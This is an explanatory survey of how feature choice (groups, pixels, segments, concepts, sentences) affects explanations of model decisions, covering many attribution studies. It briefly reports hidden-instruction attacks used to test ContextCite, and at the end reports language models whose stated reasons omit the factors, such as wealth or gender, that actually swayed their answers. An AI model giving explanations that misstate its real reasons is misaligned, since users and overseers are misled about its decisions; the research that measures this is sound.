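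They warn against comparing scores from different groupings, because each grouping defines a different game. In the bank example, income has a value of 0.45 when the three job columns are separate features and 0.40 when they are a single feature, but we can't infer anything about income from that difference.

Some group scores aren't Shapley values. Carrillo and colleagues sort features into groups such as assets and occupation, and define a group's importance as the average importance of its features. If one asset has an importance of 100 and three others have none, the group scores 25. Adding more irrelevant assets would lower the score further, so the score depends on how many questions the survey asked about assets.

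Groups can also prevent calculations that make no sense. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) deals with bank forecasts for stress tests and expected loan losses. To explain why two forecasts differ, an analyst runs the forecasting system with some inputs, such as starting data, economic scenarios or business assumptions, from one forecast and the rest from the other. Some mixtures will not run or are economically meaningless, so the paper recommends treating dependent inputs as a single player or arranging them in a justified hierarchy. A lender could treat age and years of work experience in the same way, since a 20-year-old cannot have worked for 30 years.

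Somebody still has to choose the groups in a hierarchy. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) write in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* that how well the Owen value works depends critically on this choice. With groups designed to stay consistent from one level of the hierarchy to the next, their method gave more precise attributions than other versions of SHAP on images and tables, and ran faster.

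### A routine for explaining decisions about tables

1. Fix the representation before looking at any explanations. Write down which columns count as one feature, where each bin begins and ends, and which categories are merged. Someone who makes these choices afterwards can keep whichever version gives the most convenient answer.

2. Run the explainer on the original columns, with any encoding treated as part of the model. If the explanation uses bins or merged categories, check that cases with the same description get the same decision.

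3. Run the same explanation several times with different random seeds. This shows how much the values vary when nothing has changed, and smaller differences between representations can't be told apart from chance in a single comparison.

4. Repeat the explanation under two or three reasonable alternatives without retraining the model. For age, these might be the exact number, ten equally full bins, and bins taken from a decision tree. For related features, compare separate players with a group, but look only at whether the main conclusion changes and not at the scores themselves. Leave out any alternative that mixes different decisions, as "under 50" did for Ann and Bob.

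5. Report the representation together with the explanation. Patel recommends this because the size of an attribution describes the chosen representation as well as the feature. If age comes first under every alternative, the report can say so. If it comes first under one and fifth under another, the applicant should not be told that age was the main reason.

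## Pixels, segments and concepts in images

Unlike most columns of a table, a pixel has no meaning by itself. A photo of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, has 50,176 of them, and we can learn almost nothing from the colour of any one about why a model classified the photo as a tennis racket. People who explain image classifiers therefore often group neighbouring pixels into patches called *segments*, or describe the image in concepts such as "striped". These higher-level descriptions should give fewer and more general explanations, but researchers have rarely counted the explanations of the same decisions at two levels.

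### Sufficient sets of pixels

*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) defines an explanation as a set of pixels that keeps the image's class unchanged when all the other pixels are painted in a masking colour, such as black, provided no smaller part of the set would be enough. This condition is weaker than the one for a sufficient reason, which must guarantee the class whatever colours the other pixels have.

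No explanation of this kind can contain another, so by Sperner's theorem an image of *n* pixels has at most C(*n*, *n*/2) explanations, with *n*/2 rounded down if *n* is odd. To show that a classifier can reach this limit, Chockler and colleagues imagine one that outputs yes if at least half of the pixels are green. For an entirely green image, any half of the pixels is an explanation. A 4 by 4 image therefore has C(16,8) = 12,870 explanations, and a 16 by 16 image has about 6 × 10⁷⁵. The 4 by 4 image also has 11,440 minimal changes, because painting over any nine of its pixels leaves only seven green.

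If we describe the image by the single feature "at least half green", the classifier's decision has one explanation and one minimal change. This feature is the classifier's own rule, just as the count of good months was the bank's, so the example proves only that using pixels as features can increase the number of explanations, not that it does so in real photos.

Finding a second explanation is as hard in the worst case as finding the first, so Chockler and colleagues wrote a program, MULTEX, that searches for approximate ones. It first estimates how much each pixel contributes to the class by masking large random patches and then smaller patches within them. It then masks everything outside a randomly placed circle. If the model doesn't return the original class, the program enlarges the circle, and after several failures moves it towards pixels that contribute more. Once the model returns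 the class, the program keeps only enough of the circle's pixels to produce that class, starting with those that contribute most. It repeats the search from other positions and keeps explanations that overlap no more than the user allows.

They tested MULTEX on three networks (ResNet50, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer) and three collections of photos, looking for up to ten explanations per image that shared no pixels. The table shows the results for ResNet50 on 3,923 photos from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. The last column counts only sets of pixels for which the model's confidence in the class (the probability it assigns to that class) is at least 90% of its confidence for the whole image.

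| Explanations found | Images, any confidence | Images, at least 90% of the original confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 52% |
| 2 | 18% | 31% |
| 3 | 27% | 12% |
| 4 or more | 47% | 4% |

The share of images with more than one explanation is therefore 92% or 48%, depending on how much confidence we require. A stricter requirement lowers the share partly because it makes each explanation larger, so fewer fit into an image without overlapping. With the 90% requirement, the share was 36% and 45% on the other two collections. All these figures would be higher if explanations could share pixels.

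The extra explanations can reveal faults. ResNet50 classified a photo of a tennis player as "tennis racket", and MULTEX found three explanations. Two included part of the racket, and each gave the class a confidence of about 23%. The third was part of the player's shorts, which gave the class a confidence of 25%. A program that reported only one explanation might have shown the racket and missed the shorts, just as the bank could mention a woman's income and leave out her sex.

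### Thousands of explanations, or about ten

Shitole, Li and colleagues had already looked for several explanations per image in *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020), using coarser features. They divided each image into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and searched for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the original confidence when they blurred the rest. A network called VGG needed at most ten of the 49 patches for about 80% of the 50,000 ImageNet photos.

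The reported figures for the number of separate explanations per image conflict. One table gives an average of 1.87 when explanations share no patches. Another table, for the same search, lists 79% of images as having only one explanation, which would put the average near 1.2.

*Structured attention graphs* display the results. Each explanation is at the top of a graph, and below it are the smaller sets of patches left as patches are removed one at a time, each shown with the model's confidence. If removing a patch causes a large drop in confidence, the explanation depends on that patch.

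In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) applied this method to 5,000 ImageNet photos and 13 networks, and found an average of 7 to 13 minimal explanations per image. Chockler and colleagues cite this paper when they object that the method can find thousands of explanations for one image, which they say makes the explanations uninformative. But those thousands are *sub-explanations*, parts of a minimal explanation that keep at least half of the original confidence. The table gives the averages per image for four of the networks.

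| Network | Minimal explanations | Patches in each | Sub-explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| LeViT-256 | 12.6 | 5.5 | 254 |

Sub-explanations fall short of the 90% requirement by definition, so they are not rival explanations. A large number of them means the network's confidence falls gradually as patches are removed.

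The table also suggests that explanations depend on more than the choice of features. All the networks had the same 49 patches, yet LeViT-256 had nearly twice as many explanations per image as ResNet50. Jiang and colleagues trace some of the differences between networks to *normalisation*, which rescales the numbers inside a network. Networks with batch normalisation, a common type, tend to recognise an image from any of several small combinations of patches.

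Another objection from Chockler and colleagues is better founded. The patch method accepts a set of patches if the model keeps enough confidence in the original class, even when it is now more confident in a different class. At the usual 90% threshold, this happened in about 6% of the explanations they checked for ResNet50 on ImageNet. The figure was 98% at a 1% threshold, but Shitole and colleagues used 90%.

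The same tests come closest to comparing pixels with larger features. With both programs set to 90%, the pixel search found more than one explanation for 48% of the ImageNet photos, compared with 30% for the patch search. We would expect smaller features to give multiple explanations more often, but the programs also search differently and accept different sets, so we can't attribute the whole gap to feature size.

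### Overinterpretation

A set of pixels may be sufficient for a model's classification even if people can't recognize anything in it. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photos in ten classes. They repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal reduced the network's confidence least, until only 5% of the image, about 51 pixels, was left. A ResNet18 network classified 95.2% of the full images correctly and 94.8% of the reduced ones. On images with a random 5% of the pixels, it did no better than guessing.

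Four people who looked at 100 of the reduced images classified 19.2% of them correctly on average, where guessing would give 10%. Carter and colleagues use the term *overinterpretation* for cases where a model finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to people. They also found it in the larger photos of ImageNet, where a network called Inception v3 needed an average of 9% of the pixels to reach 90% confidence. Many of these pixels lay along the border of the image. In a photo of a pizza, they were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table.

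Explanations of this kind don't hold even for another network with the same architecture and training data. A second ResNet18, trained from a different random start, classified only 26% of the first network's reduced images correctly. But networks trained from scratch on reduced images did almost as well on other reduced images as ordinary networks do on full ones. Carter and colleagues conclude that the remaining pixels contain real statistical patterns of the dataset. The result may exaggerate how much the pixels contain, because a trained network chose which ones to keep, and their positions alone could reveal the class.

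Averaging the outputs of several networks made the sufficient sets larger, as did training on images with randomly deleted pixels, and people recognised larger sets more easily. Neither method removes the problem, and Carter and colleagues warn against hiding it with explanations that are easier to understand. If a model relies on pixels that look like noise, an explanation that mentions the pizza is wrong.

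### Segments and how to hide them

LIME, which fits a weighted sum around one case, usually explains images in terms of segments. An algorithm first groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into segments. LIME then varies the image by hiding random segments, and the explanation shows the few segments with the largest weights.

An image divided into ten segments can have at most C(10,5) = 252 minimal sufficient sets, so we should expect fewer explanations than with pixels. But this is only an upper limit, and the studies of LIME's segments discussed below didn't count these sets.

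Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) compared ways of dividing images into segments for LIME in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*. They trained a network to recognise malaria in microscope images of blood cells. For each of 85 images of infected cells that the network classified correctly, they compared LIME's most important segment with the area that a person had marked as relevant. They divided the area the two had in common by the total area they covered together, so a score of 1 means a perfect match. LIME's default algorithm, Quick-Shift, scored 0.52 on average, and 0.89 after they adjusted its settings to these images. Another algorithm, Compact-Watershed, scored 0.98.

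However, the highest score doesn't identify the best explanation. Schallner and colleagues chose the settings that agreed best with the human marking, which shows where the parasite is but not which pixels the network used. They also expect Compact-Watershed to do worse on large, irregular shapes because it produces small segments of similar size.

How we hide a segment matters as much as where its boundaries are. LIME often fills a hidden segment with its average colour, but Sokol and Flach show that this can hide very little. In their example, a network classifies a photo as an Eskimo dog with 83% confidence. The confidence is still 77% when all segments but one are filled with their average colours, but only 9% when the same segments are painted black. Averaging barely changes a segment of nearly uniform colour, and the dog's outlines remain visible where segments meet.

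This can create overdetermination that has nothing to do with the model. With the hidden segments filled with average colours, the one remaining segment would be a complete explanation by the 90% rule that Shitole and colleagues used for patches, since the confidence of 77% is 93% of the original 83%. Other single segments might pass too, because the hidden ones still show the dog. With the hidden segments filled with black, the remaining segment keeps only 11% of the original confidence and fails.

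Sokol and Flach also divided 100 ImageNet photos into between 5 and 40 segments each, hid different numbers of segments, and tried eight ways of colouring the hidden ones. Black, white, four other fixed colours and random colours all had similar effects on the network's confidence. Average colours changed it least, and the gap widened as segments got smaller. Sokol and Flach therefore advise against using average colours.

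### Overdetermined X-rays

A black patch can cause the opposite problem, because the model may not have been trained on images that contain one. *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination* (White, Ngan and colleagues, 2021) avoids both problems by replacing segments with realistic content. Its method, CLEAR Image, explains why a model classifies a chest X-ray as diseased rather than healthy. An image generator first produces a healthy version of the same X-ray. CLEAR Image uses the differences between the two versions to help define the segments, then replaces diseased segments with healthy ones and runs the model on the resulting images.

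The program tries every combination of up to four segments to find minimal changes that turn the classification to healthy. It also fits an equation that predicts the model's confidence in the disease from the segments present:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

Here *s* is a constant plus a weight for each diseased segment in the image. In one example, the constant is −4.9, so the healthy version has a confidence of less than 1%. Segment 9 has a weight of 11.7, and adding it alone raises *s* to 6.8 and the confidence to 99.9%. Segment 11 alone also raises the confidence above 99%. The diagnosis is overdetermined, because either segment would be enough.

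Replacing only segment 9 can't make this X-ray healthy, since segment 11 would still be there. The minimal change in the example replaces segments 4, 9, 11 and 12. The equation predicted that this would leave a confidence of 8%, and the model gave 9%. Checks like this are important because the program uses the equation, not the model itself, to determine which segments are sufficient.

White and colleagues tested the method on 95 X-rays, including some that showed fluid around the lungs, and found that 17% were overdetermined. The program counts only segments that are sufficient by themselves, so it would miss an X-ray with two sufficient pairs. Most images needed several segments replaced at once (30% needed two, 24% three and 24% four), while 17% needed only one. White and colleagues did not count explanations in pixels for the same X-rays, so their study shows that overdetermination still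 occurs with segments, but not whether it is rarer than with pixels.

### Concepts as directions inside a network

A segment belongs to one image, whereas a concept can apply to many. "Segment 9" of one patient's X-ray doesn't exist in the next patient's, so an explanation that refers to it doesn't apply to any other case unless somebody recognises what the segment shows.

Been Kim and colleagues introduced *concept activation vectors* in 2017 as a way to find concepts inside an existing network. Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers called activations. To find the vector for "striped", we collect images of striped things and random images, record their activations at one layer, and train a classifier to separate the two groups with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector *v* is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the striped images.

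To find out whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", we calculate the following for each zebra image:

*S* = ∇*h*(*a*) · *v*

Here *a* is the image's list of activations and *h*(*a*) is the network's score for "zebra". If *S* is positive, a small step in the striped direction raises *h*(*a*). The TCAV score is the share of zebra images with a positive *S*. It describes a whole class with one number per concept, whereas a pixel attribution needs 50,176 numbers per image. But the network still works from pixels, and Canizales and colleagues point out that this kind of score doesn't show whether a concept is necessary or sufficient for a decision.

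Someone also has to think of the concept and supply the examples. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) automates this step. Its method, ACE, divides images of one class into segments of three sizes to pick up textures, parts and whole objects. It then groups segments with similar activations, discards those that fit no group, and treats each group as a concept with its own TCAV score.

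Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes. With only the five most important concepts of a class, the network kept about 80% of its original accuracy, and removing them made it misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. The most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Jerseys appeared in 48 of the 50 training images they inspected. Like the tennis player's shorts, the jerseys are a shortcut, but here the explanation applies to a whole class of images.

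These results show that a few concepts can carry most of the information the network uses. Ghorbani and colleagues added and removed concepts in order of importance and did not look for every sufficient combination, so the results don't show whether each decision has fewer explanations.

### Counting explanations made of concepts

Canizales and colleagues did look for many such combinations. They obtained a vector for each concept by feeding captions that mention it to CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. To remove a concept from an image, they translated the activations of the network they wanted to explain into CLIP's, set the concept's strength to zero there, translated the result back and ran the rest of the network. A set of concepts is sufficient if the network still predicts the same class when all other concepts are removed. For one ship image, "harbour" alone was sufficient.

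Vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts still produced far too many explanations to read. The table shows the average number per image that the most thorough search found with each of three ways of erasing concepts, in car photos that a ResNet18 classified correctly.

| Erasing method | Sufficient sets | Minimal changes |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 548 | 1,602 |
| SPLiCE | 92 | 56 |
| LEACE | none found in time | 167 |

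For satellite images of lakes that another network misclassified as pasture, the search found over 10,000 sufficient sets per image, and there may be more because the search wasn't exhaustive. The number of minimal changes for the cars also differs almost thirtyfold between erasing methods, so hiding a concept is as ambiguous as hiding a segment.

Canizales and colleagues keep the search manageable by assuming that restoring an erased concept never turns the network away from the original class. They report evidence for this, but the assumption rules out more than one flip, so we can't use their counts to determine whether concepts reduce flips.

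Concepts may improve coverage even when they don't reduce the number of explanations. Canizales and colleagues count how often each explanation recurs across a group of images. They report that a few short explanations cover a large majority of the group and also apply to new images. They did not count pixel explanations for the same images, so there is no pixel baseline for either the number of explanations or their coverage. Someone choosing concepts can still use the same approach by finding the explanations for two separate halves of a set of images and checking whether the most frequent ones match.

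High-level features that lack names can give very long explanations. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen, 2026) calculates sufficient reasons in terms of the 512 numbers that enter the last layer of a network that recognises cats, dogs and birds. The last layer is a weighted sum and each number lies between 0 and 1, so once some numbers are fixed, it is easy to work out which values of the others would be worst for the predicted class. The program starts with all 512 fixed and releases them one at a time, as long as the predicted class would still win in the worst case.

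The explanations contained on average 354 to 434 of the 512 numbers (69% to 85%), depending on the order of release. One likely reason is that the guarantee covers every combination of values from 0 to 1, including many that no image could produce. Hoarau and colleagues don't require the numbers to have a human meaning, so they translate the explanation back into a heatmap of pixels. The heatmap is easier to look at, but the guarantee applies to the numbers, not to the highlighted pixels.

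### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

In a *concept bottleneck model*, one network takes the image and gives each concept a score, such as 0.9 for "open wings". A second, usually simpler model then makes the decision from these scores alone. Training requires images that people have labelled with both the concepts and the classes. The bottleneck is meant to ensure that every decision depends only on the named concepts, whereas a concept activation vector describes a network that has already been trained.

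The scores can carry more information than their names convey, which researchers call *leakage*. Suppose a model has to tell two equally common species of bird apart, and half of the photos of each species show open wings. The concept "open wings" then says nothing about the species. But the first network might learn to give these scores:

| | Species A | Species B |
|---|---|---|
| Wings open | 0.8 | 0.9 |
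| Wings closed | 0.1 | 0.2 |

If we round each score to yes or no, it always correctly indicates whether the wings are open. But the exact score also identifies the species, so a flexible enough second model can classify every bird correctly. The explanation "because its wings are open" would then be false. The decision depends only on the exact scores, so they pass the test for coarse features. The named concept fails the test because birds with open wings get different decisions.

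*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) illustrates leakage with a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" and uses it to predict that a person is male. Such leakage doesn't lower accuracy, so ordinary tests can miss it.

The usual way to measure leakage compares the scores with the true values of the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines *task leakage* by this condition:

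*I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > *I*(*C*; *Y*)

*C* is the true value of a concept, *Ĉ* is the model's score for it, and *Y* is the class. *I* is mutual information, the amount of information that one quantity contains about another. In the bird example, the true value contains no information about the species, but the score fully determines it, so the leakage is one bit, the maximum for two equally common species. Leakage can also occur between concepts, as when the score for "open wings" contains information about the colour of the beak.

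*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both kinds for four types of model. Task leakage was 0.052 for ordinary bottleneck models and 0.098 for concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score. It was 0.108 for a probabilistic version and 0.002 for ECBM. ECBM's score is this low only because it predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts, so a low leakage score is meaningless unless the decision depends on the concepts.

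Leakage estimates also depend on the measurement method. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, tested a measure mainly on artificial data, where they could control the amount of leakage. The measure followed the expected trends, but its stability depended on the classifier used to estimate the information. Scores from different estimators are therefore hard to compare.

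One remedy is to round the scores before the second model receives them. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls such models hard concept bottleneck models. Rounding to yes/no concepts also makes it practical to count explanations exactly, since 20 concepts need only about a million runs of the small second model. There may still be many explanations, because 20 concepts allow up to 184,756 sufficient reasons. None of these works on leakage counts the explanations, so for bottleneck models, too, a reduction in their number is only expected.

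Rounding can reduce a model's accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete. In the bird example, it removes all the leakage, but the model can then only guess the species. To restore its accuracy without leakage, someone has to add a concept that distinguishes the two species, such as beak colour.

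## Tokens, sentences and concepts in text

A language model receives text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. The word "unemployment" might become the tokens "un", "employ" and "ment". Like pixels, tokens are numerous and mean little by themselves.

Whole words are often too small as well, because their meaning depends on their neighbours. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately give both "never" and "fails" a positive score, but the praise comes from the combination, since the sentence would be a complaint without "never". Sokol and Flach suggest treating such neighbouring words as a single feature, which works as long as the related words are close to each other.

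Text has an advantage over images because text models accept inputs of any length. We can remove a word entirely, instead of covering it as we would cover part of an image with a black patch. But removing part of a text often doesn't change the model's decision, because the same fact appears elsewhere in the text.

### One fact in two sentences

Suppose a bank's language model reads this file:

1. Ana Ortiz applied for a loan in May.
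2. Ortiz works as a nurse at St Anne's Hospital.
3. St Anne's Hospital has confirmed that it employs Ortiz.
4. Ortiz wants to buy a car.

The model answers "St Anne's Hospital" when asked where Ortiz works. Suppose it gives this answer whenever the file contains sentence 2 or sentence 3, and otherwise answers that it doesn't know.

| Sentences removed | Answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | St Anne's Hospital | No |
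| 2 | St Anne's Hospital | No |
| 3 | St Anne's Hospital | No |
| 4 | St Anne's Hospital | No |
| 2 and 3 | Don't know | Yes |

The answer has two sufficient reasons, sentence 2 and sentence 3, and one minimal change, which is to remove both. If we remove one sentence at a time, all four score zero, as if the model had ignored the file, so we have to test pairs to find the minimal change. Four sentences form six pairs, but 100 sentences form 4,950. If a fact were stated three times in those 100 sentences, we would have to test 161,700 triples.

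Larger units solve this problem only if one of them contains every copy of the fact. Removing a whole paragraph changes the answer if both sentences are in it, but not if the hospital's confirmation is in a letter at the end of the file. The feature "the file states where Ortiz works" covers both copies wherever they are, so the answer has one sufficient reason and one minimal change. But this feature is a concept, not a piece of text, so somebody has to find all the sentences that express it.

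The model may also have the same information from outside the source text. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) notes that a sentence can get a low score because the model already learned the fact in training. The information can also appear in the model's own answer. In the paper's example, a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." If we try to explain only the age, removing the birth year from the source text may change nothing, because the model can work out the age from the birth year it has just written.

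### Attributing an answer to sentences

ContextCite is a method for finding the sentences in a source text that led a model to write a particular statement. It removes sentences at random, half of them on average, and calculates the probability that the model would write the same statement from the rest. After repeating this at least 32 times, it fits a weighted sum to the results, as LIME does. The fitting sets most of the weights to zero, and the remaining weights are the scores for their sentences.

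A few runs can be enough because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences, while removing one sentence at a time would have taken 98 runs. The 32 runs still take about 32 times as much computation as writing the original answer, but they can be done in parallel and reused to explain other statements in that answer.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method with two small language models on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. Even with only 32 runs, the method did at least as well as the alternatives at finding sentences whose removal makes the statement less probable. The alternatives included removing one sentence at a time and using the model's *attention weights*, which indicate how strongly the model draws on each earlier token.

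Random removal also handles the Ortiz file better. If the original answer counts as 1 and "don't know" as 0, sentence 2 gets a weight of ½, because the model always gives the original answer when sentence 2 is present but only half the time when it is absent. Sentence 3 also gets ½, and the other two sentences get zero.

This advantage shrinks as a fact is repeated. If five sentences name the hospital, each has a weight of 1/16, and a random removal deletes all five on average once in 32 times. With 32 runs, there is a 36% chance that none deletes all five, in which case the answer never changes and every score is zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their method to fail when many sentences contain the same information. They suggest checking the scores against a few extra removals, but in this example those could easily miss the problem too.

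The method suits cases where the cause appears only once. In one test, attackers hid an instruction in the text to make the model misbehave. The sentence with the hidden instruction got the highest score in 90 of 91 successful attacks on one model, and in 85% to 90% of cases in two much smaller tests on another model.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried scoring single words, on a dataset of questions about short passages. The word scores predicted the effects of random removals less well than sentence scores had on other datasets. The researchers suggest this may be because a statement can depend on many words, and because words depend on each other more than sentences do. In one answer about a football match, the word with the highest score was "26", which means little without "yard field goal".

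But sentences also depend on each other. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Removing the sentence about Charlie deletes where he lives and also makes "he" refer to John, so we can't tell which of the two changes affected the answer.

### From paragraphs down to words

An explanation can combine levels by starting with large units and dividing only the important ones. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called MExGen. It scores paragraphs or sentences first, then splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and scores the text again.

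Scoring sentences first and splitting only the top ones into words saves many runs. Suppose a text has 40 sentences of 20 words each, and scoring each unit takes one run. Scoring every word takes 800 runs. Scoring the sentences takes 40, and splitting the top three into words leaves 60 words and 37 sentences to score, so the total is 137.

Because the model outputs text rather than a yes or no, MExGen also needs to measure how much an answer has changed. It can use the probability the model gives to the original answer or, if the model's owner doesn't reveal probabilities, the similarity between the new answer and the original.

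Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the highest-scoring units, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured how much the output changed. The table compares three versions of MExGen with PartitionSHAP, the standard method for text in the SHAP software. Higher numbers are better, but they are comparable only within a row. C-LIME is a version of LIME that alters only a few units at once, and L-SHAP estimates Shapley values by altering only a unit and its neighbours.

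| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | One unit at a time | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| Short summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| News summaries, DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| News summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Questions on a paragraph, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

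C-LIME did better than PartitionSHAP in every row, but only slightly in three of them. The choice of units doesn't explain all of MExGen's success, because in one comparison another version of LIME received the same units and still did worse.

Repeated facts cause particular trouble for a method that starts with large units and splits them into smaller ones. If two sentences each get a score of zero because either is enough, the method splits neither, and the words that matter never appear in the explanation. L-SHAP can also miss a copy far away in the text, because it alters only nearby units. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies MExGen to three newer language models and splits only the top-ranked sentence into words, so the word-level explanation would include words from at most one of the two sentences about Ortiz's job.

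It is unclear whether readers want the extra detail. Monteiro Paes and colleagues showed explanations of summaries to 88 people who work with language models, and found no significant preference between sentence scores and scores at a mixture of levels.

### Searching for combinations

A separate score for each sentence can't show whether the sentences repeat each other or are needed together. Suppose the bank asks which city Ortiz works in, and the file names her hospital in one sentence and the hospital's city in another. The model now needs both sentences, but each has a Shapley value of ½, as it did when either one was enough.

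The two cases differ in their *interaction*, which compares the effect of two units together with the sum of their separate effects. Let *f* be 1 if the model gives the original answer and 0 if it doesn't. For two sentences *a* and *b*, the interaction is

*f*(*a* and *b*) − *f*(*a* only) − *f*(*b* only) + *f*(neither)

| | Value of each sentence | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Either sentence is enough | ½ | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 |
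| Both sentences are needed | ½ | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 |

A negative interaction is therefore a sign of repetition. Finding interactions is difficult because 100 units form about 79 million groups of up to five. SPEX, a method by Kang and colleagues, relies on the observation that usually only a few groups matter. It uses an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering a message from a noisy signal, to choose which units to hide, then works out the important groups from the model's outputs.

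In one test, the source text had 128 sentences, and people had marked the three needed to answer a question. SPEX identified those three as the most important group of three. In another, GPT-4o mini got an altered version of the trolley problem wrong 92% of the time. The trolley was heading away from the five people, so there was no need to pull the lever. SHAP rated the two occurrences of "trolley" as the most harmful words. SPEX found that those words were harmful in combination with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was answering the familiar version of the puzzle.

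For 100 units, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce this to about a tenth in *ProxySPEX*. They found that when a group of units matters, the smaller groups within it usually matter too. Decision trees are good at learning such patterns, so ProxySPEX trains a set of trees to predict the model's output when some units are hidden, then extracts the interactions from the trees. On four datasets, it reproduced the model's outputs about 15% to 25% more accurately than scores for single units did.

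About 60 of 2,000 random removals would delete all five copies of a repeated fact, so this search is much less likely to miss the fact than a search with 32 runs. But the result can be hard to read. Butler and colleagues needed about 200 terms to describe a model's response to a single input without losing accuracy, and Kang and colleagues warn that going through interactions by hand can be slow. To be readable, the explanation would have to show only the strongest few interactions or merge the repeated sentences into one feature.

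### Sentences in a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text also needs a suitable unit of analysis. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) uses sentences because they are more coherent than tokens and less likely than paragraphs to mix several steps. The study examined 20 pieces of reasoning by a 14-billion-parameter model, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten hard mathematics problems. These averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, or about 29 tokens per sentence.

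They didn't simply delete a sentence. To measure its importance, they had the model continue 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it. In the first group the model often wrote much the same sentence again, so they kept only the continuations that began with a clearly different one. They then compared the final answers:

importance = D(answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after the original sentence)

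Here D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero if they are the same.

By this measure, the most important sentences were those that made a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer at once, makes calculations seem most important instead. Bogdan and colleagues explain that a calculation may be necessary for the answer but already determined by an earlier plan. If we remove the calculation, the model will probably redo it.

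In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five hexadecimal digits of four bits each make 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three bits, and the model reached it after deciding in sentence 13 to convert the number to decimal. Continuing the reasoning from different points showed that sentence 13 sharply raised the chance of a correct answer. The method that forces an immediate answer did not detect this effect, because the model had not yet done the conversion at that point.

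Continuing the reasoning 100 times per sentence takes a lot of compute, because a piece of average length could require over 14,000 continuations. Bogdan and colleagues also write that their analyses don't yet fully account for overdetermination, where several independent routes lead to the same later sentence.

### Concepts altered by another model

A sentence, like an image segment, belongs to a single case, but a concept such as "the applicant's gender" can occur in thousands of texts and in many wordings. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) uses concepts to check whether the reasons a language model gives for its answers are the ones that influenced those answers.

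In one example, GPT-3.5 compared two applicants for a nursing job, a man of 54 and a woman of 26. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. With the genders swapped and everything else the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70%. Its explanations mentioned age, skills and character but never gender.

Their method automates this test. A second language model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question with one concept removed or replaced. The model under study then answers each version 50 times. A concept's effect is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers to the altered and original questions. The faithfulness score is the correlation between this effect and how often the model's explanations give the concept as a reason, so it is high if the model mostly mentions the concepts that affect its answers.

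In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven. The task is to say which of them is generally incompetent, and "undetermined" is one of the options.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of what the men were doing | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Explanations that mention it | 100% | 100% | 55% |
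| Effect of the men's wealth | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Explanations that mention it | 2% | 0% | 10% |

GPT-4o always gave the men's activities as a reason, although these hardly affected its answer, and never mentioned their wealth, which did affect it. It almost always chose "undetermined" and explained that the question was ambiguous. But when the information about wealth was removed, it often chose the man who asked for help. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training had taught it to avoid judging people when a question mentions their social identity.

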